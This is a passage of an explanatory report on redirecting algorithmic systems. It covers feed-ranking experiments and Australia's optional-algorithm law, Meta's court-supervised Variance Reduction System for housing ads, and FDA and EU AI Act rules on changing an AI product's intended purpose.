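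These results support each other, since three teams found small changes in the same direction. Comparing the ten-day experiment with the one that lasted several months gives no sign that the effect builds up over time, because the fall was at least as large after ten days. This isn't evidence against a build-up either, because the two experiments changed different posts for different people, and the margin of error around the 1.5 degrees easily includes 2.1.

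Bluesky, a smaller network, has an open design that lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers don't need an extension to study it. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first imitated the engagement-based ranking of large platforms. The second showed the newest posts first. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", gave less weight to politically extreme users, held back people who post constantly, and favoured constructive posts over toxic ones. The researchers compared what the feeds showed by using language models to classify about 20 million posts.

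The engagement feed contained 5.1% more moralised, emotional or group-against-group content than the newest-first feed before the election and 23.1% more after it. Moral outrage rose by as much as 79%. After the election, the engagement feed also raised perceived dislike of the other party by about 4.5 points and made people enjoy Bluesky less. The diversified feed contained 6% to 7% less of the divisive content than the engagement feed, and people enjoyed Bluesky at least as much as before.

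The diversified feed helped people judge more accurately what kinds of political talk others approve of, but it didn't significantly reduce animosity. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result of Stray and colleagues, whose larger experiment found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. Brady and colleagues designed their study to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations, about seven times as large, so they could easily have missed one that small.

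The Bluesky study also suggests why changing a feed for everyone has limited effects on behaviour. Only 13.6% of participants liked, shared or otherwise engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. A new ranking could therefore do little to reduce toxic behaviour among most participants, because they showed little of it to begin with.

### Feeds without a ranking goal

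A platform could stop predicting what users will do and show them posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. This avoids having to find a better goal or decide what counts as constructive. It isn't neutral, though, because an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as many places in the feed as a friend who posts once.

During the 2020 US presidential election campaign, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, found that the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, showed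 less from like-minded sources or took out political advertisements also left political attitudes unchanged.

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows why we can't conclude that ranking has no effect on people's politics. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

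The table shows the percentage-point change each switch made in the share of people who gave an answer or followed an account, compared with people who stayed on their old feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
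| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The group that switched off was three times as large as the other, so a small sample can't explain the lack of effect there. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

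Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional news media. People who saw the conservative posts began to follow conservative political activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed then shows the activists' posts because the user follows them, so removing the ranking goal doesn't undo its earlier effect on which accounts people follow.

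This would reconcile the X experiment with Meta's. The Meta study only switched the algorithm off, for people who had already used it, and on X, too, switching it off had no political effect. Other differences could matter. X and Facebook have different content and owners. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about current events, and people change their minds about those more readily than about which party they support.

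The researchers assigned the new feed at random, but participants had chosen their starting feed themselves. This complicates the comparison between turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The quarter who had left X's default for the chronological feed may react more strongly to an algorithm, or may have had less experience of one. The effect of turning the algorithm on is well supported for them, but it may be different for somebody who opens an account today.

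### Australia's optional algorithm

On 8 September 2026, the Australian government announced a plan to offer this choice nationwide. Under the plan, described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users that they can choose their default feed, either personalised recommendations or only posts from the friends and creators they follow. According to Jungco (2026), in *Australia Makes Social Media Algorithms Optional*, the proposal covered users over 16, since Australia already bans younger children from social media.

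Several apps already have a "Following" tab, but a tab is different from a default. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that an app can offer such a tab and still return the user to recommendations at every visit. Under the plan, the app would keep the user's choice between visits.

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which contains the plan, on 25 November 2026. The Act also requires online services to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and that the Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's global revenue. The original proposal set the maximum at 109 million Australian dollars, which GeekRadar says still applies to companies for which 5% of revenue would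 be less than that.

Australians do not have the new choice yet. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty and is still consulting on the detailed feed rules, which will determine what services must offer the choice and how the controls work. The plan specifies which accounts a non-personalised feed draws on but not the order of the posts, so a platform might still be able to rank friends' posts by predicted engagement. Opposition leader Angus Taylor calls the law a "blank check for political censorship" and has promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election.

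Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to the plan two days after its announcement. He said that without ranking, Instagram would be far less engaging and interesting, and creators who rely on the app to reach an audience would suffer (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

Mosseri is probably right about engagement. People used X more with the algorithm on, and in the Meta experiment they used Facebook and Instagram less with it off. But a less engaging feed isn't necessarily worse for its users, since people on Bluesky enjoyed the engagement feed less. Users who prefer Instagram's recommendations will also be able to keep them. The objection about creators is stronger, because a new photographer or comedian has few followers and depends on recommendations to strangers. If many people choose the follow-only feed, established accounts will have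 an advantage.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Before the vote, the Greens wanted platforms to get users' explicit consent to show them algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the law instead lets people opt out. The difference could be large, because many people ignore notifications. In the X experiment, 76% of participants had been using the default algorithmic feed, although they could have switched to the alternative with one tap.

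The X results also suggest that opting out will matter more to new users than to long-standing ones. People who opt out when they open an account may never see the recommendations that lead users to follow activists, but those who opt out after ten years will keep a list of accounts that the algorithm helped to build. A notice that also offered a review of that list would solve part of this problem, though neither the government nor the platforms appear to have proposed one.

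The Australian research centre ADM+S considers the right to turn off personalised recommendations a sensible start, but argues that reform shouldn't stop at chronological order. It would prefer to separate a social network from the system that ranks its posts, so that users could keep their friends while choosing another organisation's ranking. Bluesky already works somewhat like this. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people on Bluesky and related apps use and create prosocial feeds. Unlike the browser extension, these feeds could run on phones and for as long as people want them. However, their first users will be people who sought out a less divisive feed, and they may not be the ones who write most of the divisive posts.

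## Meta's housing advertisements under a court settlement

In 2022 the US government sued Meta for discrimination in its housing advertisements. The settlement required Meta to change how it chooses who sees these ads, meet numerical targets and submit its results to an outside reviewer. This left the company with less freedom over housing ads than its executives had over what Facebook's feed should maximise. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the change in how Meta delivers these ads as the first of its kind.

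### How an ad reaches people

The advertiser first chooses an audience, such as adults in and around Charlotte, North Carolina. Everyone in that audience is eligible to see the ad, but most budgets pay to reach only a small share of them, and Meta's system selects which people those are.

Whenever an eligible person uses one of Meta's apps, the system holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. It gives each ad a score:

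total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them.

Suppose an advertiser bids $20 for a click on an ad for a flat, and the ad has a quality score worth $0.10. Meta's model gives Ana a 2% chance of clicking and Ben a 1% chance, so the ad's total value is $0.50 in Ana's auction and $0.30 in Ben's. If the best rival ad is worth $0.35 in both, Ana sees the ad for the flat and Ben doesn't. The formula doesn't include their sex. But if women click on ads like this one more often than men, most of the people who see it over thousands of auctions will be women.

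### Skewed delivery without targeting

Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad, even when the advertiser can't target by gender, age or ZIP code. Outside researchers had already demonstrated this. In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a test that uses pairs of ads to separate the effect of Meta's algorithms from the advertiser's targeting, and found that delivery was skewed by gender and race. Later studies, which Imana and colleagues summarise, found skews in job and education ads that may break anti-discrimination law.

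Meta tells advertisers the gender and location of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build audiences with only Black voters from some parts of the state and only White voters from the rest.

Imana and colleagues used this method to advertise a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women. Their audience lists had equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. With ordinary delivery, 60% to 65% of the ad's showings went to Black users. This skew does little harm in a shampoo ad, but a similar one in housing ads can keep people from learning about a home they could have rented.

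### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department filed its complaint on 21 June 2022, after the federal housing department investigated. It alleged that Meta's system discriminated by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed.

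That sum is trivial for Meta, so the terms about its software mattered much more. Meta agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that relate directly to the characteristics the Act protects. It stopped using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads. It also had to build a new system to correct skewed ad delivery.

Meta had accepted some measures in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, but a later audit found that Special Ad Audience still produced demographically biased audiences. The hospital risk score similarly disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. The 2022 settlement therefore went beyond limits on targeting and set requirements for who actually saw the ads.

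The two sides still had to agree on how large a correction to require. If they had failed, the settlement would have ended within months. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court in a letter that they had agreed, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

### How the system narrows a gap

Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads on 9 January 2023 and announced it in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The system applies to ads that advertisers declare as housing ads. Meta also looks for undeclared housing ads and refuses to run them.

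The system first calculates a baseline from the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of ads they saw. If an audience is half men and half women, but the women saw 50% more ads, the baseline is 60% women.

Once enough people have seen the ad, VRS counts its impressions by group. Users report their own gender, but Meta has no record of their race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which gives a probability for each group. Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability exceeds 50%. Meta then adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called *differential privacy*, to keep anyone from working out an individual's estimated race.

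VRS compares these noisy totals with the baseline:

gap = ½ × Σ |group's share of baseline − group's share of the ad's impressions|

The sum covers men and women for sex, and Black, Hispanic, White and all other users for race. The result, called "variance" in the settlement, is roughly the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the ad to match its baseline.

For example, suppose the baseline for the flat is 52% women and 48% men, but 640 of its first 1,000 impressions go to women. The gap is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12), or 12%.

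To narrow the gap, VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid by an adjustment factor. For each potential viewer, a model trained on past data chooses whether to raise or lower the bid, based on which it predicts is most likely to help. The model receives only a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the gap, not the viewer's race or gender.

In the earlier example, multiplying the bid by 1.5 in Ben's auction raises the ad's total value from $0.30 to $0.40, which beats the rival's $0.35. Multiplying it by 0.6 in Ana's auction lowers the total from $0.50 to $0.34, so she no longer sees the ad. Meta's prediction of who will click stays the same.

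If VRS splits the next 1,000 impressions evenly, women will have received 1,140 out of 2,000, or 57%, and the gap will be 5%. To close the gap completely, VRS would have to give men 600 of those 1,000 impressions, well above their 48% share of the baseline. When a campaign starts with a large skew, VRS therefore has to favor the underrepresented group later. In Imana and colleagues' tests, VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so a very short campaign might end before VRS can correct the skew.

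### The targets and the reviewer's findings

The agreement set targets for the share of housing ads with a gap within 10% and within 5%. These targets rose in three stages during 2023. The table gives the first and final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the Justice Department described as the vast majority. It also shows the results from the first and fifth reports by the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse.

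| Gap | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets were slightly lower for the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too. Its compliance was verified in all five reports, which cover January 2023 to August 2024. But results were consistently worse for race than for sex, and even the final target allowed up to 19% of these ads to have a racial gap above 10%.

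Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the percentages from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that the results matched Meta's exactly. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right, because Guidehouse had no access to individual users' data and didn't run any ads of its own.

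The reviewer also created artificial users and ads to test Meta's calculations, including the effect of the privacy noise. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the average racial gap in these data was 5.0% without noise and 6.7% with it. The noise reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. If an ad matches its baseline almost perfectly, random errors can only make the gap look wider. On average, the noise probably made Meta's compliance look worse than it was.

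The noise affected individual ads much less predictably. When Meta processed the same artificial data 30 times, the measured gap for one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. Since VRS also uses noisy totals to adjust bids, it may sometimes correct a gap that is mostly noise.

The 2024 report raised other issues, such as samples of the eligible audience that were too small and impressions left out because Meta didn't know the user's sex or location. Guidehouse calculated that even the largest possible effect of these problems was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten its targets.

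### An outside test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as housing, which turns VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and falsely declared one copy of each as housing.

Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The two copies went to separate but similar audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Because the copies might then face different competition from other advertisers, the team repeated every test on three pairs of audiences. The team ran 36 pairs of ads, half testing race and half testing gender.

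Without VRS, the racial gap exceeded 10% in all 18 tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baselines, so they used the average audience of the ads under VRS as an estimate. Because the estimate came from those same ads, they were almost certain to look close to it. But ads chosen to attract different groups also ended up with similar audiences, which is good evidence that VRS was working.

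The gender results suggest that the target for gaps by sex was fairly easy to meet. Even without VRS, the gap was within 5% in 15 of 18 tests (83%), close to the 84.5% that the settlement requires. The sample is small and contains no real housing ads, but it shows why a compliance rate means little unless it is compared with the rate without VRS. VRS did make a clear difference to the racial gaps.

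Ads under VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. A likely reason is that VRS sometimes has to pass up cheap impressions in one group and buy more expensive ones in another. Advertisers therefore pay to correct a skew that Meta's own system produced, although Meta doesn't tell them how VRS has changed their bids.

VRS did not always benefit the people it was supposed to help. Over the three race tests of the hair product ad, the ad reached 602 fewer Black people and only 170 more White people with VRS. In the three gender tests, it reached 401 fewer women and 141 fewer men. This is known as *levelling down*, which means making groups more equal by giving the better-off group less without giving the other group more.

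Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with a single $20 campaign under VRS, the divided budget reached more people in each group. Fairer delivery therefore doesn't require the loss of reach seen under VRS. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal shares of impressions, so the experiment doesn't show that this method would meet the court's targets.

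Housing advertisers can't divide their budgets this way themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by gender. Meta would have to divide the budgets for them using its estimates of race, which are less reliable than the voter records in the experiment.

### What the targets leave out

The settlement's measure is based on impressions rather than the number of people reached. If the baseline is half men and half women, showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman produces a gap of zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting how many different people in each group saw the ad, so that showing it repeatedly to the same few people would give no advantage.

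A 10% limit is also much looser for a small group than for a large one. Suppose Hispanic users make up 10% of an ad's baseline and the ad reaches none of them. If those impressions go to White users instead, the gap is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%, and the ad passes. The stricter 5% limit would catch this case, but it would still let an ad exclude a group that made up 5% of the baseline.

Every ad counts equally towards the targets, whether it has 2,000 impressions or two million. Imana and colleagues illustrate the problem with about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions. If the racial target applied to these ads, Meta could exempt 19% of them. Choosing the largest would exempt 79% of impressions, while choosing at random would exempt only 19%. There is no evidence that Meta favours large advertisers in this way, but such favouritism couldn't be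 detected from the reviewer's percentages alone. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would make it detectable.

The complaint also concerned religion, disability, family status and national origin, but VRS measures only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. An ad could show no gap on either and still reach very few families with children.

The targets cover only housing ads. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to US job and credit ads in 2023, and said it would soon do the same for housing and job ads in Canada. When Imana and colleagues declared their hair product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without VRS. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but the results suggest that Meta applied a weaker correction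 where no court had set a target.

### Meta's position and its critics

Austin, who was Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the industry's approaches to algorithmic fairness were still evolving but that Meta could not wait for consensus. Meta presents VRS as a way to make delivery fairer while protecting privacy, and cites the reviewer's reports as confirmation that it has met its obligations. The U.S. Department of Justice was also optimistic at the start, concluding in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that VRS would "substantially reduce" the gaps by sex and race.

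The critics mostly accept that VRS narrows the gap it measures. They object that a narrower gap needn't mean more people hear about homes, and that outsiders can't check enough of the process. Imana and colleagues want reviewers to run test ads, see costs and access Meta's internal data. They add that Meta's public documents don't specify the amount of privacy noise, which makes it hard to tell real skew from random error. Guidehouse notes that the compliance agreement defines the noise settings, but this doesn't help outside researchers.

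Another proposal would reduce the role of predicted clicks. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), published by the advocacy group Upturn, recommends asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on a platform's view of what is relevant to them. Imana and colleagues similarly suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. Relying less on predicted clicks makes sense for housing, because someone who has never clicked on a rental ad may still need a flat next month. It wouldn't remove every skew, though, because if other advertisers bid more for women than for men, a housing ad that bids the same for both would still lose more of the auctions for women.

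### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, but neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened then. It is also unclear whether VRS is still running, though Ebadolahi described it as in use in July 2025. In September 2026, Meta still listed housing as a special ad category on its help pages, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies. Meta also limits targeting for ads in that category, so the listing doesn't prove that it still adjusts the bids.

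If the settlement ended on schedule, it no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or report to a reviewer. Researchers could check whether VRS still works by repeating the paired-ad test, which requires only an advertising account and a modest budget. Advertisers would have trouble noticing a change, because Meta never showed them how VRS affected their bids.

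## What the law requires when an AI product's purpose changes

The court settlement required Meta to change how it delivers housing ads. Medical device law more often stops a company from changing its product's purpose until a regulator has agreed. Some changes that would help people outside a system's original specification count as new purposes, which usually require new evidence.

### Why authorisation depends on purpose

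In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then authorises it for a particular *intended use*. Nearly all radiology AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. The 510(k) process requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

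The FDA authorises a device for a particular use because the same program can be accurate for one purpose and harmful for another. The hospital risk score predicted costs well but did harm when hospitals treated it as a measure of illness. A maker therefore generally has to apply to the FDA again before changing a device's intended use or making any other change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

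This works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker could improve every month. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their models after a regulator authorises them. In December 2022, Congress wrote a partial solution into law, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

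### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 edition explains the same three parts in detail.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. These may include retraining on more data of the same kind, adding compatible equipment, or adding a limited new input, such as the patient's age. A maker can also plan to improve the device for a particular group of the patients it already covers. The description must specify whether people or software will make the changes, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

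The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker has to keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass mark in advance. If the new model fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The protocol also covers how the maker will tell users about updates and watch for problems afterwards.

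Tests should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Otherwise, if the protocol allows each update to be two percentage points less accurate than the last, the product's accuracy could fall by ten points over five updates.

The *impact assessment* compares the benefits of each change with its risks, including the risk of bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all.

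*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original's targets for *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease it correctly identifies, and *specificity*, the share of people without the disease it correctly rules out. The maker also had to check that the update performed no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

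### What a plan may not change

By law, every change in a plan has to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA generally also expects changes to stay within the *indications for use*, which specify the condition and the patients, because it is hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for other conditions or patients. The 2025 guidance still gives no blanket permission for new intended uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

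The FDA's 2024 edition illustrates the limits with invented products, each of which already has a plan.

| Software | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses skin lesions for primary care providers | Running on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version to patients |
| Sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Giving fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it starts |
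| Flags X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube | Detecting more misplaced tubes, on more X-ray machines | Also flagging collapsed lungs |
| Recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | Retraining for them with a different reference standard |

The collapsed-lung feature needs a new submission even though it is as accurate as the feeding-tube feature. The patient version of the skin software would analyse images as before. But a doctor can examine a lesion that the software has misjudged, while a patient who gets a reassuring result may never see a doctor.

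The ventilator example matters most for redirection. The intended use stays the same, but the maker still needs a new submission because the plan specified a different *reference standard*, which is the answer that the maker treats as correct. A reference standard plays the same role as a label, so replacing a poor label with a better one can require new authorisation.

Although the guidance is not binding, it is based on binding law. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally considered adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can respond with seizures or injunctions.

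### Stroke software for a new scanner, then for healthy people

Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans in emergency departments and moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist reads all the scans anyway, so the software changes only the order in which they are read. The company has an authorised plan that lets it add support for new scanner models.

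When a hospital buys a new scanner, the company collects scans from it, retrains the software and runs the tests in its protocol. Suppose the original version detected 92% of strokes, and the plan requires the company to show that the new version detects at least 87%, allowing for chance. If the new version detects 455 of 500 strokes, or 91%, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 88.5%, so the company can release the update without asking the FDA. If it detects 445, or 89%, the interval extends down to 86.3% and the update fails.

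The company then proposes to sell the software for screening healthy people. A plan can't cover this, because the software would go from sorting a queue of patients with symptoms to looking for disease in people without symptoms. The FDA also has separate categories for triage software and for software that detects or diagnoses disease, as the American College of Radiology (ACR) explains in its comments on a petition to the agency.

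The table shows why the FDA would want new evidence. It uses invented numbers of strokes and an assumed sensitivity and specificity of 90% for the software in both groups.

| | Emergency patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Strokes | 200 | 10 |
| Strokes flagged | 180 | 9 |
| False alarms | 80 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 0.9% |

A false alarm in the emergency department moves one scan ahead of others for a few minutes, while in screening it sends a healthy person for more tests. Even these figures may be too optimistic, since a stroke that causes no symptoms may be harder to see on a scan. The tests for the new scanner provide no evidence that screening would save lives, though it might.

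These rules restrict makers more than doctors. US law generally allows a doctor to use a legally marketed device on a patient for a purpose its maker never proposed, so a clinic could try the triage software on healthy patients even though the company couldn't market it for screening.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used this option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers call this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They suspect unidentified barriers, because makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans.

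Another study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The radiology review counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Those 22 and the 28 from 2024 make 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the studies must have counted differently. One possible reason is that the FDA's database doesn't always match its summaries of individual devices. The radiology review found discrepancies for 9 of its 34.

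The public also learns little about what the plans contain. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of plans reported all four elements they looked for: the three parts and a way of notifying users. In the radiology review, public documentation scored an average of 5 out of 8. None of the public summaries covered continuous performance monitoring or specified how far performance could fall before the maker had to retrain the model. The full plans may cover both, but hospitals and patients can't check.

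### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Duties under the EU's AI Act also depend on a system's intended purpose. They are strictest for *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and software for hiring, education and credit. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must put it through a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer, is a *deployer* and has fewer duties.

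Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system also counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding those uses, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules just by excluding such uses in its terms of service.

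A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the original assessment didn't anticipate and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the original assessment are exempt, much like changes under an FDA plan. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description has to be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

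Another company can take on the provider's duties in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it hasn't changed the underlying model. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if it gives all its staff the chatbot and someone in human resources uses it to compare candidates. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers.

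In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It later uses the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover them. If the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor provides, the risks may change even though the code and training data don't. It is unclear whether this counts as a substantial modification. Much of the redirection operators do involves adjusting scoring weights in this way.

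Updates can also affect systems that nobody has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. If the maker of the first program improves it for elderly patients, its scores change, and the second program may start to miss patients because its maker tested it on the old scores. This could happen even if the update fully complied with the first program's change plan.

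Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. These companies would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, but the difficulties in the examples are real. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law published on 24 July 2026 that took effect three days later (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendments delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

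| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. In the meantime, medical software remains subject to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which a company that changes the intended purpose of a device on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A company that rebranded the stroke software for screening would therefore have had to meet those obligations even before the AI Act existed.

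The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that produce images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such images, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the provider hasn't taken reasonable safety measures. A deployer who uses a lawful image generator to make such images also breaks the rule, whatever its provider intended.

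### Reusing personal data

Redirecting a system often means reusing data as well as software. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organisations may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. They can't later process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. This principle is called *purpose limitation*.

Before using personal data for a new purpose, an organisation has to assess whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the person has consented or a specific law permits the new use. It considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people and any safeguards. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. Using health data also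 requires one of a short list of legal grounds.

A hospital that scanned patients to treat them could probably show that adapting the stroke software to its new scanner is closely linked to that purpose. Giving the scans to an insurer that wanted to predict customers' illnesses would be much harder to justify. Using them to train a screening product falls between these cases, and the hospital's ability to justify it may depend on whether the project counts as research.

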